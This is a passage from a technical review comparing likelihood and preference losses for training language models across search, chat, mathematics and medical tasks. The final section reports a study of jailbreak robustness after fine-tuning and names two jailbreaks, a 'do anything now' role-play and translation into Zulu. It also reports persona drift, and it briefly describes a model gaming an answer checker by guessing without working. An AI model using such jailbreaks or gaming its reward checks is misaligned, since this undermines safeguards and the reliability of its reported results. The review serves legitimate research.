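For a more realistic test, Sarangi and Sinha used the search model that writes identifiers for passages. It was BART-large, and it searched MS MARCO, a public dataset of 8.8 million passages. They took one early, one middle and the final checkpoint from its original training and trained each further. They labeled identifiers as successes or failures using passage relevance scores from a separate model.

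They measured reward in two ways. Sampled reward is the average score of identifiers drawn according to the model's probabilities, so a model can do well by putting most of its probability on a few good ones. Beam reward instead gives equal weight to 100 high-probability identifiers found by beam search. The hinge rows show results for the best of 45 combinations of ω and margin, chosen on separate queries.

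| Further training | Sampled reward, early checkpoint | Sampled reward, final checkpoint | Beam reward, middle checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.631 | 0.438 |
| SFT on successes | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.417 |
| DPO | 0.490 | 0.651 | 0.474 |
| SimPO | 0.358 | 0.620 | 0.474 |
| DPO + SFT | 0.527 | 0.657 | 0.474 |
| Hinge, no reference model | 0.683 | 0.720 | 0.476 |
| Hinge, reference model | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.486 |

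SFT raised sampled reward but lowered beam reward at all three checkpoints. DPO and SimPO gave much lower sampled reward than SFT but higher beam reward. Whether imitation (SFT) or comparison (DPO and SimPO) looks better therefore depends on the decoding method. The best hinge settings beat SFT on both measures, by margins many times the standard error of about 0.001, so picking the best of 45 settings can't account for the result.

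The low sampled reward of DPO + SFT is odd, because Sarangi and Sinha tried λ up to 2, where the likelihood term should dominate and the model should behave much like SFT. They may have selected the baselines by a measure other than sampled reward, in which case the sampled columns understate what a mixture with DPO can do.

The best value of ω also changed with the measure. Sampled reward was highest at high ω and large margins. Recall, the share of relevant passages that appear among a model's first 100, was highest at an intermediate ω in two of the four combinations of loss and checkpoint. As ω increased from 0, recall started high and fell quickly when margins were small, but rose and then fell when they were large.

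Recall at 100 depends on which passages a model finds, not on their order. To examine finding and ordering separately, Sarangi and Sinha used the relevance model to order each model's 100 passages. Models trained with an intermediate ω and a large margin had found the best sets, while models trained with the pure preference loss were best at ordering passages on their own. In search, then, finding good passages and ranking them call for different balances between likelihood and preference.

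These results differ from those of the bandit, where reward was highest at ω = 0, likely because BART has far more possible answers. The bandit has 32 options, all of which can appear in the training data, while BART can write a vast number of identifiers, and training covered at most 100 per query. A pure preference loss can therefore move probability from the chosen identifiers to ones that nobody has scored, as in the likelihood displacement seen in chat models. An SFT term resists this shift. Sarangi and Sinha didn't test this explanation, but a simple test would be to score the identifiers that gain probability at ω = 0.

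### A graded sweep in a chat model

The same researchers ran a smaller sweep on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. The starting model wrote answers to 8,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model converted each answer's quality into a success probability between 5% and 95%. A random draw labelled each answer a success or a failure, so a good answer could be labelled a failure, or a poor one a success. Each prompt contributed four successes and four failures. The hinge loss used total log-probabilities with margins of 27.8 and 278.1, or about 0.1 and 1 per token for a 278-token answer.

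The table shows the average success probability of the trained model's answers to new prompts. The starting model scored 0.525, SFT 0.547 and DPO 0.588.

| λ | ω | Reference model, margin 27.8 | Reference model, margin 278.1 | No reference model, margin 27.8 | No reference model, margin 278.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.636 | 0.509 | 0.560 | 0.592 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.555 | 0.574 |
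| 1 | 0.5 | 0.558 | 0.554 | 0.559 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.553 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.554 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.545 | 0.549 | 0.543 | 0.548 |

The pure preference loss scored highest in three of the four columns. In the first column, it beat SFT by 0.089, but giving the likelihood term 20% of the weight cut that lead to 0.033, and an equal mixture cut it to 0.011. Comparing only the endpoints would have missed that a small likelihood weight removed most of the lead.

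The results differ in the second column, where the loss has a large margin and a reference model. Pure preference training scored 0.509 there, worse than no training. Giving the likelihood term 20% of the weight raised the score to 0.581, which is also above pure SFT. Sarangi and Sinha had proved that a loss with a reference model never lowers the average success rate, but their proof concerns the exact minimum of the loss, which three passes over the data evidently did not reach. With so large a margin, pairs can keep producing full-strength gradients for the whole run, and the model may have moved too far from its starting point.

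There are two reasons for caution about this sweep. The reward model that produced the training labels also graded the results, so the scores could include gains from exploiting its mistakes. Sarangi and Sinha also searched over learning rates and selected settings using separate prompts, so the learning rate may differ between rows.

### Mixing the losses or training in stages

The strongest case for a mixture comes from mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. They then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, and trained the model on these pairs in several ways.

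| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO + SFT with λ = 1 | 73.1% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO + SFT | 73.1% |

The mixture beat both pure losses by a wide margin. Running SFT before DPO did not have the same effect, so the likelihood term seems to have helped because it was optimized at the same time as the preference term. With twice as many examples, SFT still trailed the mixture, 66.9% to 74.8%.

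The log-probabilities suggest why the mixture was more accurate. SFT made the correct solutions more probable, but it raised the probability of the incorrect ones almost as much. DPO widened the gap between them while making the correct solutions less probable, especially when it started from the SFT model. Only the mixture made the correct solutions more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. SFT and DPO were both much less accurate than the mixture, so accuracy did not track either the log-probability of the correct solutions or the gap alone.

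The result also bears on a question that Sarangi and Sinha left open. In their theory, a preference term adds nothing when a reliable checker labels the answers and the model has fully learned the successes. Here the labels came from an exact check of the final answer, and the preference term still added almost eight points over SFT. Accuracy was measured on problems outside the training set, where a model that has learned the training solutions perfectly can still fail.

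Pang and colleagues then had the trained model write new solutions and repeated the process, which raised accuracy to 78.0%, then 81.1%, then 81.6%. These later gains are weaker evidence about the loss, because each round also changed the data.

Gorbatovski and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion for chat. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with ORPO and ASFT, two losses that normally combine imitation and comparison in one stage. They compared this one-stage training with running SFT first and then training on only the preference term. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

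| Loss | Start from base model, keep SFT term | Start from SFT model, keep SFT term | Start from SFT model, remove SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 14.8% | 13.4% | 24.1% |
| ASFT | 14.5% | 11.4% | 16.4% |

Removing the SFT term nearly doubled ORPO's win rate. ASFT gained less, which is consistent with its preference term still containing the full likelihood loss. Each entry uses its own best learning rate, so the last two columns differ in learning rate as well as in the SFT term, but the learning rate alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than ten points.

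SFT alone won only 6.7%, while SFT followed by DPO won 23.4%. Both stages used UltraFeedback, so these figures help with the attribution problem in the earlier SimPO experiments. Imitating UltraFeedback's chosen answers produced a weak chat model, and most of the gain came when training also compared them with rejected answers. The DPO model had more training in total, but one-stage ORPO, with a similar training budget, reached only 14.8%.

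Mixing worked better for GSM8K, while training in stages worked better for chat. This may be because the chosen GSM8K solutions are verifiably right, whereas a better answer could still beat the chosen chat answers, a distinction drawn by Yin and colleagues. The source of the answers could also matter, since Llama wrote nearly all the GSM8K solutions itself, while the UltraFeedback answers came from other models. Neither explanation has had a fair test, because the two studies also differ in model size and preference loss. A fair test would run the mixed and staged versions of one loss on both tasks, using answers from both sources for each task.

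Gorbatovski and colleagues also left a gap in the weights they tested. Their best one-stage setting was λ = 1, the most preference-heavy value on their grid, where ω is 0.5. They tested nothing between that and ω = 0, which they used in the second stage, so a mixture with a small likelihood share might have done as well as the pure preference term or better.

They also varied the amount of SFT before preference training, from 1% to 100% of UltraChat's roughly 208,000 conversations. With 5% to 10% of the data, the models reached at least 95% of their full-data score. Likelihood training was useful preparation for preference training, but a fairly small amount provided most of the benefit.

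### How much of a difference between losses is tuning

ORPO and ASFT have no β in their original form. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one to scale the log of the odds. They then trained eight preference losses from SFT models, with at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On summaries of Reddit posts, tuning β alone raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. On AlpacaEval 2, the gains were 8.3 and 3.5 points.

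After tuning, the models trained with seven of the eight losses won between 90.2% and 92.6% of the comparisons on the summaries, and the ASFT model won 87.2%. The SFT model won 35.6%. Without tuning, ASFT would have seemed to fail at a task it can do nearly as well as the others.

One difference remained on harder chat prompts, between losses that compare the two answers and losses that score each one separately. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO compare the answers, so they depend on the gap between them. The other four losses push the chosen answer up and the rejected one down whatever the gap. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, Llama 3.1 8B had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% with the comparing losses and 13.5% to 17.3% with the others. If the grouping had no effect, the four comparing losses would take the top four places 1.4% of the time, because only one of the 70 ways to split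 eight losses into two groups of four produces that result. Mistral 7B showed the same separation, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama gave mixed results.

These results are useful evidence about moving from a likelihood objective to a preference objective, even though nobody varied ω. Separate-scoring losses also use the rejected answers, so the rejected data alone can't explain the advantage of losses that compare the answers directly. Direct comparison appears to help on difficult chat tasks, at least for models of seven or eight billion parameters. The advantage is small compared with the effect of tuning, and it did not appear on the summaries.

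### A weight tuned on one benchmark

Yuan and colleagues searched for the best likelihood weight by adding SFT on the chosen answers to DPO, with λ at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They started from a Llama 3 8B model that had already had SFT and trained it on UltraFeedback. A weight of 0.03 scored best on AlpacaEval 2, raising the length-corrected win rate from 24.3% under plain DPO to 26.1%, while the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. The model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 56.3% of pairs, barely up from 55.9%.

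The improvement is small enough that selecting the best weight could explain much of it. If five settings were equally good and had independent errors of about one point, which is usual on this benchmark, the best would score about 1.2 points above their average by luck. Yuan and colleagues report scores only for the winning weight, so readers also can't tell whether quality changed smoothly with λ or hardly changed at all.

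They capped the SFT weight at 0.5 because they judged that SFT should remain a minor part of the loss. At that weight, the SFT and DPO terms had about the same value when training began. The two terms could still influence training unequally, because β changes the size of DPO's gradient but not its initial loss.

The SFT weight λ is easier to compare across studies when converted to SFT's share of the total upward push on the chosen answer's average log-probability. DPO uses total log-probabilities, so at the start of training its push equals β/2 times the number of tokens. For a 200-token answer and β = 0.01, the value Yuan and colleagues used in a head-to-head test on the same model, DPO's push is 1. An SFT term averaged over tokens, with λ = 0.03, then supplies about 3% of the total. Pang and colleagues used β = 0.1 and an averaged SFT term with λ = 1. For a 100-token solution, DPO's push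 is 5 and SFT supplies about 17% of the total. The two values of λ differ by a factor of 33, but the shares differ by a factor of less than six.

Even a complete curve of AlpacaEval scores would leave much of the alignment question unanswered. A model's win rate could stay constant while it refuses more harmful requests or admits less uncertainty, and the weight that maximises the win rate could be a poor choice for both behaviours. The search experiments show that this is a practical concern, because the ranking of SFT and DPO reversed when the measure changed. The best weight found by tuning on one dataset may also reflect how good that dataset's chosen answers are to imitate.

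A win rate also doesn't measure variety. The judge sees one answer to each prompt, so a model loses no points if it would give nearly the same answer every time it was given that prompt.

### Diversity and the two parts of the KL penalty

Models often become more repetitive after preference training. To find out whether the loss is responsible, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, looked at the KL penalty in RLHF and DPO. The penalty does two jobs. It rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, a quantity called entropy, and it penalises answers that the reference model finds improbable. A single β normally controls both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight α:

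$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is DPO when α equals β. With a higher α, a smaller gap between the trained model's log-probabilities produces the same scaled margin, so the loss stops widening the gap sooner.

Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to another and the reference model finds the two equally likely. In the exact solution, the odds of the popular answer are 4 to the power 1/α. The probability that the model gives it is:

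| α | Probability of the answer that 80% of people prefer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (equal to DPO with β = 0.1) | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 80% |

At α = 1 the model reflects people's preferences in proportion. Hu and colleagues showed that DPO can't do this in general at any β. In practice, Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values of α worked best. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in Slocum and colleagues' training data. Much of that disagreement was probably due to error, and a model that reproduces it faithfully reproduces the errors too.

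One experiment fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers and raised the ratio α/β from 1 to 11, with β fixed at 0.1. Higher ratios increased entropy, which made the answers more varied and eventually worse. The usual alternative is to raise the temperature of a DPO model, which makes the choice of each token more random. Changing α gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. High temperatures soon produced nonsense, because one improbable token can make the rest of an answer incoherent, whereas α changes the probabilities of whole answers.

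The diversity of a model's answers also affects which problems it can solve. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral model on UltraFeedback and had it attempt mathematics problems up to 128 times each. DPO was best on easy and medium problems, where it helps to concentrate on the most likely method. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the more diverse model beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result at 128. DPO would have done better on a benchmark that allowed only one attempt.

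Varying α/β also changed calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On two multiple-choice tests, DPO made the model more overconfident than it had been after SFT. Raising α/β reversed this and eventually made the model better calibrated than the SFT model, with about the same accuracy. Since the preference data did not change, the loss must account for at least part of the overconfidence and the lost variety, but not necessarily all, because the choice of answer pairs can also narrow what a model writes.

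Experiments can also vary the direction of the KL penalty. RLHF and DPO use reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's answers, so a model can drop many of the reference model's answers and keep a few without a large penalty. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and heavily penalises dropping any of them. SFT also uses the forward direction, but averages over the training answers instead of the reference model's.

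Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derived a DPO-style loss for a family of penalties between the two. With u for the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, they replace log u in DPO with:

$$\frac{1-u^{-a}}{a}$$

As a approaches 0, this becomes log u, which gives ordinary DPO, and a = 1 gives forward KL. If a rejected answer falls to a tenth of its original probability, its score is −2.3 under DPO, −4.3 at a = 0.5 and −9 under forward KL. Under forward KL, a modest fall therefore produces a large margin, and the push on the rejected answer fades before its probability gets very low.

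Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Accuracy in the table is the share of test pairs in which the model favoured the preferred answer. The last column is a measure of how many different two-word sequences appear in 25 answers to each prompt.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
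| a = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| a = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| a = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Diversity rose and accuracy fell as the penalty moved towards forward KL, though accuracy did not fall at every step. The forward KL model's accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance, so it had learned very little about what people prefer. Its outputs may be diverse mostly because it changed little after SFT, and a DPO model stopped early at the same accuracy might be just as diverse. Comparing the penalties at equal accuracy would separate the effect of the penalty's direction from the effect of learning less.

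## Experiments that reweight correct and incorrect answers

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so training on such problems needs neither a judge nor preference pairs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives each one a reward of +1 or −1. Training then makes the correct solutions more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. Researchers can change how much each group counts, so that the model learns only from correct solutions, only from incorrect ones, or from any mix of the two.

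The success-only end resembles SFT, except that the model keeps writing new solutions during training, so the data are on-policy. Each run therefore trains on different solutions, and any effect of the weight includes the effect of that difference.

### Penalties alone can teach mathematics

Zhu, Xia and colleagues put a weight λ on the correct solutions in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025):

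$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;+ \sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The method is called W-REINFORCE because λ = 1 gives REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm. At λ = 0, the model learns only from its mistakes. Dropping the second sum instead makes the model learn only from its successes.

The experiments measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. A model that solves each of them half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. A model that always solves one and never solves the other scores 50% on both measures. A high pass@k at large k therefore requires a model to keep some chance of solving nearly every problem.

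The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight solutions per problem in each round. The table gives results on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a much harder competition. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that use both correct and incorrect solutions.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
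|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| W-REINFORCE, λ = 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Training on correct solutions alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 11 points, but the untrained model scored higher with as few as four attempts per problem. Training on mistakes alone raised pass@1 slightly more, without lowering accuracy at 256 attempts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k as a general tendency of reinforcement learning on language models. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less informative because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

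W-REINFORCE did well on both measures, but Zhu and colleagues tested only one intermediate weight, so the results do not show how performance changes between the endpoints. The comparison with PPO and GRPO is imperfect because those two had a small KL penalty and the single-sided runs did not. When the model learned only from mistakes, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps, which did not happen at λ = 0.1.

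### The two endpoints have the same exact gradient

The difference between the endpoints is surprising, because their losses are almost the same. The probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions sum to 1, so lowering the total probability of incorrect solutions is the same as raising that of correct ones. If P is the probability of a correct solution, the W-REINFORCE loss simplifies to 1 − (1+λ)P. Changing λ only rescales the exact gradient, and Adam would cancel most of the rescaling.

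The endpoints differ because training estimates the gradient from a few samples. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.5 to a wrong step and probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 to two right steps. The table shows how much each draw raises or lowers the three steps' scores, multiplied by the probability of that draw.

| Draw | Wrong step | Right step A | Right step B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, rewarded | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
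| B, rewarded | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.16 |
| Total from rewards | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Wrong step, penalised | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

Rewarding A takes probability from B, although B is also right, whereas penalising the wrong step raises the probability of both. Over many draws, the rewards for A and B add up to exactly the same update as the penalty, but with eight samples they may not. The difference is clearest once the model always gets the problem right. The exact gradient is then zero, and training on mistakes stops because there are none left to penalise. Training on successes continues to reward whichever right steps the model happens to draw, so one of them can gradually disappear by chance.

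This fits the measurements of Zhu and colleagues, in which entropy fell quickly when the model learned only from successes and stayed close to the untrained model's when it learned only from mistakes. Other training details, such as the limit on the size of each update and the averaging over tokens, could also contribute. In any case, the loss of variety comes from the way training approximates the objective, not from the exact objective itself.

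### Weights on above-average and below-average answers

Most questions people ask an assistant have no answer that a program can check. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the same weighting on medical questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B wrote four answers to each question, and a combined reward scored them for format, word overlap with a reference answer, similarity in meaning and quality of reasoning. Answers that scored at or above the average for their question counted as positive, and the rest counted as negative. A good answer could therefore count as negative if the other three were better.

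The table shows scores from a reranker, a model that rates how close an answer is in meaning to the reference. CMD contains general medical dialogues and RJUA contains urology cases. Where a cell has two scores, the second is from a run that used the same ratio with both weights five times as large.

| Positive weight : negative weight | CMD | RJUA |
|---|---|---|
| Negative only | 0.792 | 0.971 |
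| 1 : 20 | 0.778 | 0.903 |
| 1 : 10 | 0.808 | 0.958 |
| 1 : 5 | 0.754, 0.793 | 0.983, 0.976 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| 5 : 1 | 0.763, 0.752 | 0.931, 0.970 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.724 | 0.922 |
| 20 : 1 | 0.749 | 0.933 |
| Positive only | 0.688 | 0.940 |

Scores tend to be lower when positive answers dominate, but neither column changes steadily. On CMD, the score falls, rises and falls again as the weights move from negative-only to equal. Some of this is probably noise. The two CMD runs at 1 : 5 differ by 0.039. Apart from one of those two, every run that weights negative answers at least as heavily as positive ones differs from the negative-only run by less than that. Zeng and colleagues conclude from RJUA that 1 : 5 is the best ratio, but the best run on CMD used 1 : 10. With one score per setting, the table is better evidence for favoring negative answers in general than for any particular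 ratio.

That preference depends on both the measure and the starting model. When a language model judged the CMD answers, positive-only training scored 0.783 and negative-only training 0.544, the reverse of the reranker's order. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RJUA, positive-only training had the higher average reranker score, 0.944 to 0.858. But when the reranker scored only the best of eight answers, negative-only training scored higher, 0.994 to 0.970, because its answers, though worse on average, varied enough to include better ones.

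Zeng and colleagues proposed adjusting the positive weight during training. Their method multiplies a base weight by the ratio of current to initial entropy, so rewards count for less as the model's answers become more uniform. On RJUA, the method averaged 0.664 over four measures, slightly below the 0.672 of the best fixed weight. But it was less sensitive to the starting weight. Its reranker scores varied by 0.030 across three starting weights, compared with 0.080 for fixed weights.

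### Where learning only from mistakes fails

How well negative-only training worked in mathematics also depended on the model. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models. They used DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, as the method that learns from both correct and incorrect solutions. Negative-only training matched DAPO at pass@32 on just one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for which Zhu and colleagues had reported their main results.

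On Qwen3-8B-Base, both endpoints failed. The model trained on successes learned to guess the final answer without showing any working, which the checker rewards whenever the guess is right. The model trained on mistakes began to write garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties move probability away from likely tokens, and some of it eventually reaches tokens that make no sense. On a third model, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind of solution alone hurt performance, while training on both improved it.

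Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning, which may be why penalties worked so well for it. When a model already has good alternatives, probability taken from a mistake is likely to move to one of them. *ResRL* (2026) suggests that penalizing incorrect solutions can also suppress valid reasoning, because correct and incorrect solutions often share much of their content. The same kind of gradient conflict causes likelihood displacement in preference training.

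These failures are evidence against learning only from mistakes, but not against giving mistakes more weight. Tang and colleagues also ran W-REINFORCE on all three models, and its average over five reasoning tests was about one point above DAPO's each time. The gain was consistent but small, roughly the size of the reported errors. They also varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying the weight of either correct or incorrect solutions by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and leaving the other unchanged. Counting correct solutions half as much as incorrect ones gave the best validation performance. Runs with the same ratio behaved similarly even when the absolute weights differed.

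In this sweep, the weights changed the objective as well as the sampling noise. DAPO scales each reward according to how often the model solves the problem. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, each correct solution counts nine times as much as each incorrect one, and at 90% the ratio reverses. A larger weight on correct solutions therefore shifts training toward hard problems, and a larger weight on incorrect ones shifts it toward problems the model mostly solves.

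### Changing the pull on unlikely answers

SFT and preference losses differ in whether they use bad answers, but they also differ in how hard they pull on good answers that the model finds unlikely. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, varied the second property without any rejected answers in the data. Each training example was a question with its correct final answer. P is the probability that the model reaches that answer, summed over all the reasoning it might write first. The loss is based on the Tsallis logarithm, a generalisation of the ordinary logarithm from statistical physics:

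$$\ell_q = \frac{1 - P^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

At q = 0 the loss is 1 − P, so minimising it maximises the success rate, as reinforcement learning with a checker does. As q approaches 1, the loss approaches −log P, the likelihood loss on the final answer. Ordinary SFT on worked solutions also trains the model to reproduce one particular line of reasoning.

All values of q give the same gradient direction for a single example. Only the size changes:

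$$\nabla \ell_q = P^{-q}\,\nabla(1-P)$$

| | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier at P = 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Multiplier at P = 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

A higher q gives more weight to the unlikely answer, whereas a higher learning rate would scale the updates from both examples equally. The gradient of 1 − P contains a factor of P, so at q = 0 it nearly vanishes when success is very unlikely. At q = 1, the multiplier cancels that factor. In a simplified model of training where everything else stays constant, raising P from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 998 units of time at q = 0, about 60 at q = 0.5 and about 6 at q = 1.

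To estimate the gradient, Lin and Ie had the model write 16 or 32 chains of reasoning per question and computed the probability of the correct answer after each one. These probabilities provide a training signal even when no attempt succeeds. In their tests, they gave the model no instructions about the task or the answer format, so its initial chance of success was extremely small. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. A dash marks a setting they did not run.

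| q | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0% | – | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | – | 43.7% |
| 0.75 | 30.5% | 0% | 45.2% |
| 0.85 | – | 45.0% | – |
| 1 | 21.9% | 38.4% | 33.8% |

Below a threshold value of q, which depended on the model, training did not get started in the time available. Above the threshold, accuracy was highest at a q below 1. Lin and Ie suggest that this is because a large multiplier makes the gradient estimate less accurate and makes the model learn wrong labels faster. They tested the second explanation by replacing 20% of the FinQA answers with wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 21.9% to 15.6% at q = 1, but only from 30.5% to 29.6% at q = 0.75. These differences are large, although most settings were run only once.

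The results show that changing the weight training gives to unlikely answers can turn complete failure into success, even with no rejected answers in the dataset. However, the method can also lower the probability of lines of reasoning that make the correct answer less likely, because it compares each line with the others for the same question to reduce noise.

In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same family of losses to ordinary SFT, where the data are fixed and the loss doesn't lower the probability of sampled answers. They computed the loss separately for each target token, so q = 1 is standard cross-entropy and q = 0 gives a much smaller gradient on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, trained separately for each kind of task.

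| Task and measure | Before training | q = 1 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 0.9% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Medical questions, accuracy | 22.8% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Character-art puzzles, similarity to the right answer | 30.2 | 33.4 | 14.3 |

A weaker pull toward unlikely target tokens improved results in mathematics, made almost no difference on medical questions and made results much worse on the puzzles, which were unfamiliar to the model. Neither loss produced an exact solution to any puzzle. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the model had already learned. In a subject the model has already learned, an unlikely target token is often noise or an arbitrary choice of wording, and training strongly on it disrupts that earlier learning. In an unfamiliar task, the unlikely tokens are what the model has to learn.

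The effect of the loss therefore depends on the data and the starting model, even when both losses use only the target answers. In mathematics, a preference loss could beat SFT partly because cross-entropy gives too much weight to unlikely tokens, a problem that can be reduced without rejected answers. Adding a q = 0 run on the chosen answers to such a comparison would help measure how much of the gain comes from contrasting them with rejected ones.

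## Comparisons of the two losses on the same data: safety and character

A model can get better at mathematics while becoming easier to manipulate, so we can't tell which loss is better for alignment from accuracy alone. In 2026, several groups trained models on the same examples with different losses, then tested behaviour that the examples did not cover, such as whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after training on school mathematics.

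### Harmless data and resistance to jailbreaks

Fine-tuning a finished assistant on a narrow task can weaken its refusals even when every example is harmless. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this depends on the loss by training five chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with six objectives: SFT, DPO, ORPO and three modified forms of SFT. Of the modified forms, conditional fine-tuning puts a marker for "safe" or "unsafe" in front of the prompt. Inoculation prompting rewrites half of the prompts to openly ask for some bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will produce it only when asked. KL-regularised fine-tuning penalises distance from the starting model.

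The researchers trained the models on GSM8K and sets of engineering, legal and cybersecurity questions, stopping each run after a fixed number of tokens between 25,000 and 800,000. They then sent the models harmful requests using five jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusals. One jailbreak is an instruction to play a character who can "do anything now", and another is an instruction to translate the request into Zulu and respond to the translation. The researchers used a classifier to determine which attacks succeeded.

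Up to 50,000 tokens, the choice of loss made little difference to safety. With more training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B became steadily more vulnerable under SFT and DPO, and it was least vulnerable under ORPO. At 800,000 tokens, 8.7% of attacks on the ORPO model succeeded, and it solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 9.3% and 73.5%. Some of the ORPO model's robustness may therefore come from having learned less, and a comparison at equal accuracy would help show how much.

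The table gives the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training.

| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
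| KL-regularised | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

The margins of error are between 1.0 and 1.9 points, so the objectives are practically indistinguishable on three of the four datasets. On GSM8K, ORPO has the lowest rate and KL regularisation the highest, which fits poorly with Vennemeyer and colleagues' conclusion that KL regularisation limits vulnerability. The averages understate the gaps in longer runs because they include short runs, where the objectives don't differ. Even so, the evidence that the loss matters for jailbreaks comes mainly from long runs and is strongest on one dataset.

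### Changes in a model's character

The same models also answered questionnaires about the Dark Triad, a psychologists' term for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave the answer typical of someone with the trait. This probability rose clearly under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting once training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, and it rose most under SFT. They call this persona drift. ORPO and KL-regularised training produced no statistically significant drift at any training length. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed fairly stable under most objectives, so the drift was not part of a general decline.

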